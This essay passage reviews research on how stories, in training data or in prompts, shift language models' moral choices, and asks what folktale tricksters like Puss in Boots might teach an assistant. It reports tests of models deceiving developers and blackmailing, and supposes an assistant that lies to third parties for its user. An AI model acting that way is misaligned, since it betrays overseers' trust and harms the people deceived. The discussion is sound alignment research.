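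The researchers suggest that most of the words in long stories go to scenery, plot and other characters, and that small models may be unable to generalize from a kind deed on a raft to a decision about deceiving a developer. The focused documents also had an unfair advantage, since the team had generated them about the same situations that appeared in almost two-thirds of the test questions. The results for fiction were more hopeful when the researchers told the model that it was the virtuous being from the stories, as it then made fewer harmful choices than the model trained on ordinary text. But the story-trained model's training text had most discussion of AI removed, which lowers the rate of harmful choices anyway, so the stories may have contributed little.

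The test couldn't show whether Huck's own lies in the rewritten novel had any influence on the model. Huck lies throughout the book, often to protect Jim, who is escaping from slavery, and readers usually admire him for it. The test questions covered how an AI should behave, and the team had no model trained on the original novels for comparison.

A larger test gives more reason for caution. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI researchers trained a bigger model on the documents that Tice and colleagues had released, then trained it to reason about mathematics and code. On multiple-choice questions like the original ones, documents with good examples still helped and those with bad examples still hurt, though by less. In realistic conversations, the two kinds of document had similar effects on most tests, and both versions of the model did at least as well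 as one trained without the documents. When the model worked on its own as an agent, the three versions had indistinguishable average scores.

On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs even did better than the one trained on documents about good ones. The researchers have no firm explanation, but suggest that examples of misconduct may make it easier for a model to learn later what to avoid. Their idea resembles the theory that Coyote teaches by bad example. On the blackmail test, though, training on good examples worked better, as it had at Anthropic. The two companies used different documents and different later training, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Together, the results make it risky to assume that a model will copy whatever the characters in its training text do.

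### A bedtime story in the prompt

Putting a story in the prompt takes much less computation than training on it, and leaves the model unchanged. *The Power of Stories* (Großmann, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) used this method with material closer to folktales than any used in the training experiments. Four copies of a Llama model played a game in which each received ten tokens a round and could put any number into a shared pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.5 and divided it equally, so the group did best when everyone gave, but each player did best by keeping its own tokens. Before the game, each copy received a summary of a story and a note saying that its mother had read it this story every night and that the story influenced its behavior.

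| What the players received | Share of tokens given when all had the same story | Average earnings when players had different stories |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 55% | 74 |
| An instruction to maximise their own reward | 48% | 91 |
| A nonsense story about a plumber | 72% | 68 |
| "Odyssey" | 71% | 68 |
| "Soup" | 77% | 68 |
| "Turnip" | 95% | 65 |
| "Old Man and Sons" | 96% | 64 |

The last two stories, apparently traditional tales about joining forces, produced almost complete cooperation. But the nonsense story raised giving as much as the "Odyssey" did, so part of the effect does not come from a story's message. The note in the prompt is also, in effect, an instruction to imitate the story. Großmann and colleagues acknowledge that the cooperative stories contain many words about teamwork, and those words alone could produce the result.

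In mixed groups, the players given the most cooperative tales became dupes and earned the least, while those told to look after themselves earned the most. A tale of universal sharing seems to work well only when all the players have received it, which is a good argument for the kind of conditional norm that many folktales suggest.

"Soup" is probably the story in which a hungry traveller claims he can make soup from a stone and gets the villagers to add the other ingredients. If so, the traveller gains from his lie, and the players still became more generous after the story. But the villagers also get a good dinner, so the result can't distinguish a lesson about trickery from one about sharing. Großmann and colleagues list experiments with stories focused on deception as future work.

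Grim stories can also shift a model's answers. In *Bad company corrupts good morals*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave ten models accounts of crime, betrayal, cruelty and deceit before a set of multiple-choice moral questions. Accuracy fell by 12 to 31 per cent on average. The models did worst on ambiguous cases and questions about vulnerable people, while their judgements of plain dishonesty changed less.

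Lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean worse values, because some models became more tolerant of minor wrongs while others became too strict and condemned harmless acts. Yu and colleagues compared the stories with no story, so any long, irrelevant text might have caused some of the errors. Length and irrelevance can't explain all of them, because the same events lowered accuracy more when told in the first person than in the third. Most folktales use the third person and their violence is usually brief, so they would probably have a weaker effect than a murderer's confession, though this is a guess.

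### Do good characters outnumber bad ones?

If most stories favour kindness and honesty, a model trained on all of them might favour them too, even if some tales reward fraud. Rigby, Saremi and colleagues (2026) state in *The Storyteller in the Model* that stories favouring prosocial behaviour are "statistically dominant" in human text. Their article reviews other people's research and gives no count of stories to support this.

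Rigby and colleagues' evidence is indirect. Another team found that language models play virtuous characters well and villains badly, replacing subtle malice with crude aggression and convincing deceit with obvious moralising. That team blamed safety training, which discourages models from producing deceitful or cruel text. Rigby and colleagues reply that safety training itself comes from a culture whose stories are mostly prosocial. This reply assumes what they need to show. They also concede that training on human feedback changes models so much that it is hard to trace a tendency back to the original text. A better test would be to see how well models play villains before safety training, since a shortage of convincing villains in the original text should affect those models too.

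The claim may still be true of characters in general, because Michalopoulos and Xue's count of successful tricksters covers only motifs about tricks, and most stories are about other things. But a collection could reward nearly every lie even if nine out of ten of its characters were decent. What happens to the liars matters more for a norm of honesty than how many of the other characters are kind.

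### What would carry over to folktales

None of these experiments varied whether deceit was rewarded. Researchers changed who misbehaved, how often, and how the character seemed to feel, but no team trained one model on a tale in which the liar wins and another on the same tale with the liar caught. The researchers who told children about George Washington did change the story's ending, though imperfectly.

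The training stories differ from folktales in other ways too. Machines wrote or rewrote them, many have hardly any plot, and most of those meant to improve an assistant are about AIs. Larger collections of moral tales exist, but they are also machine-written. *TF1-EN-3M* (Nadăș, Dioșan and colleagues, 2025) contains three million fables written by small language models and offered for uses that include teaching values to AI. Every fable follows the same plan, from a character with a trait, through a conflict and its resolution, to an explicit moral, so a tale without a lesson, like the Russian thief's, would not fit.

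Human-written text may also affect an assistant less than model-written text. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on human-written documents that they had linked to misaligned behavior, and the models did not become broadly misaligned. Models fine-tuned on questions and answers that a model had generated from the same documents did, in up to about 10 per cent of replies. The human-written documents often just made the models write like web pages instead of answering. By analogy, a model fine-tuned on the Grimms' tales might mainly learn to write in the style of a fairy tale.

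Those doubts still apply, but if resemblance matters as much as *Story Imprinting* suggests, the Master Thief should have little influence on an assistant, because he works for himself and takes pride in outwitting the people he talks to. Puss in Boots is a much closer match to an assistant because he is a capable and loyal helper, though he lies to other people on his master's behalf.

Extending the result from stories about office workers to "Puss in Boots" is an inference, but it suggests a specific risk. The harmful advisers in the experiment turned against the people they were helping. An assistant that behaved like Puss would serve its user faithfully by deceiving other people, for example by inventing an employment history to impress a landlord. A test that checked only whether the assistant was honest with its user would miss this deception.

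Several things reduce the risk. Puss is one character in a vast amount of text, while the experimental stories repeatedly showed a single habit. Models also train on criticism of the tale, including complaints that it rewards an impostor, and developers train assistants directly to be honest. Puss also behaves unlike an assistant when he threatens farm workers and eats his host. His being a cat might not matter much, though. In early trials for *Story Imprinting*, AI characters had no clearly greater influence than human ones, so a character's species or kind may affect models less than it affected the children who learned more from a boy than from a rat. But those trials didn't include animals.

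The ending may not matter much either. The harmful advisers had influence although they stood to gain almost nothing in their stories. If folktales affect a model the same way, a version of "Puss in Boots" in which the king exposes the cat would be about as risky as Perrault's, and counting which tricksters prosper would not reliably predict what a model learns. But the ending could matter more in folktales, since a full plot gives a model far more information about how a lie turns out than those short scenes did. Folklorists already have material for a comparison. Basile's cat tells the king similar lies to those of Perrault's cat, for a similar master, but her master proposes to throw her out of the window.
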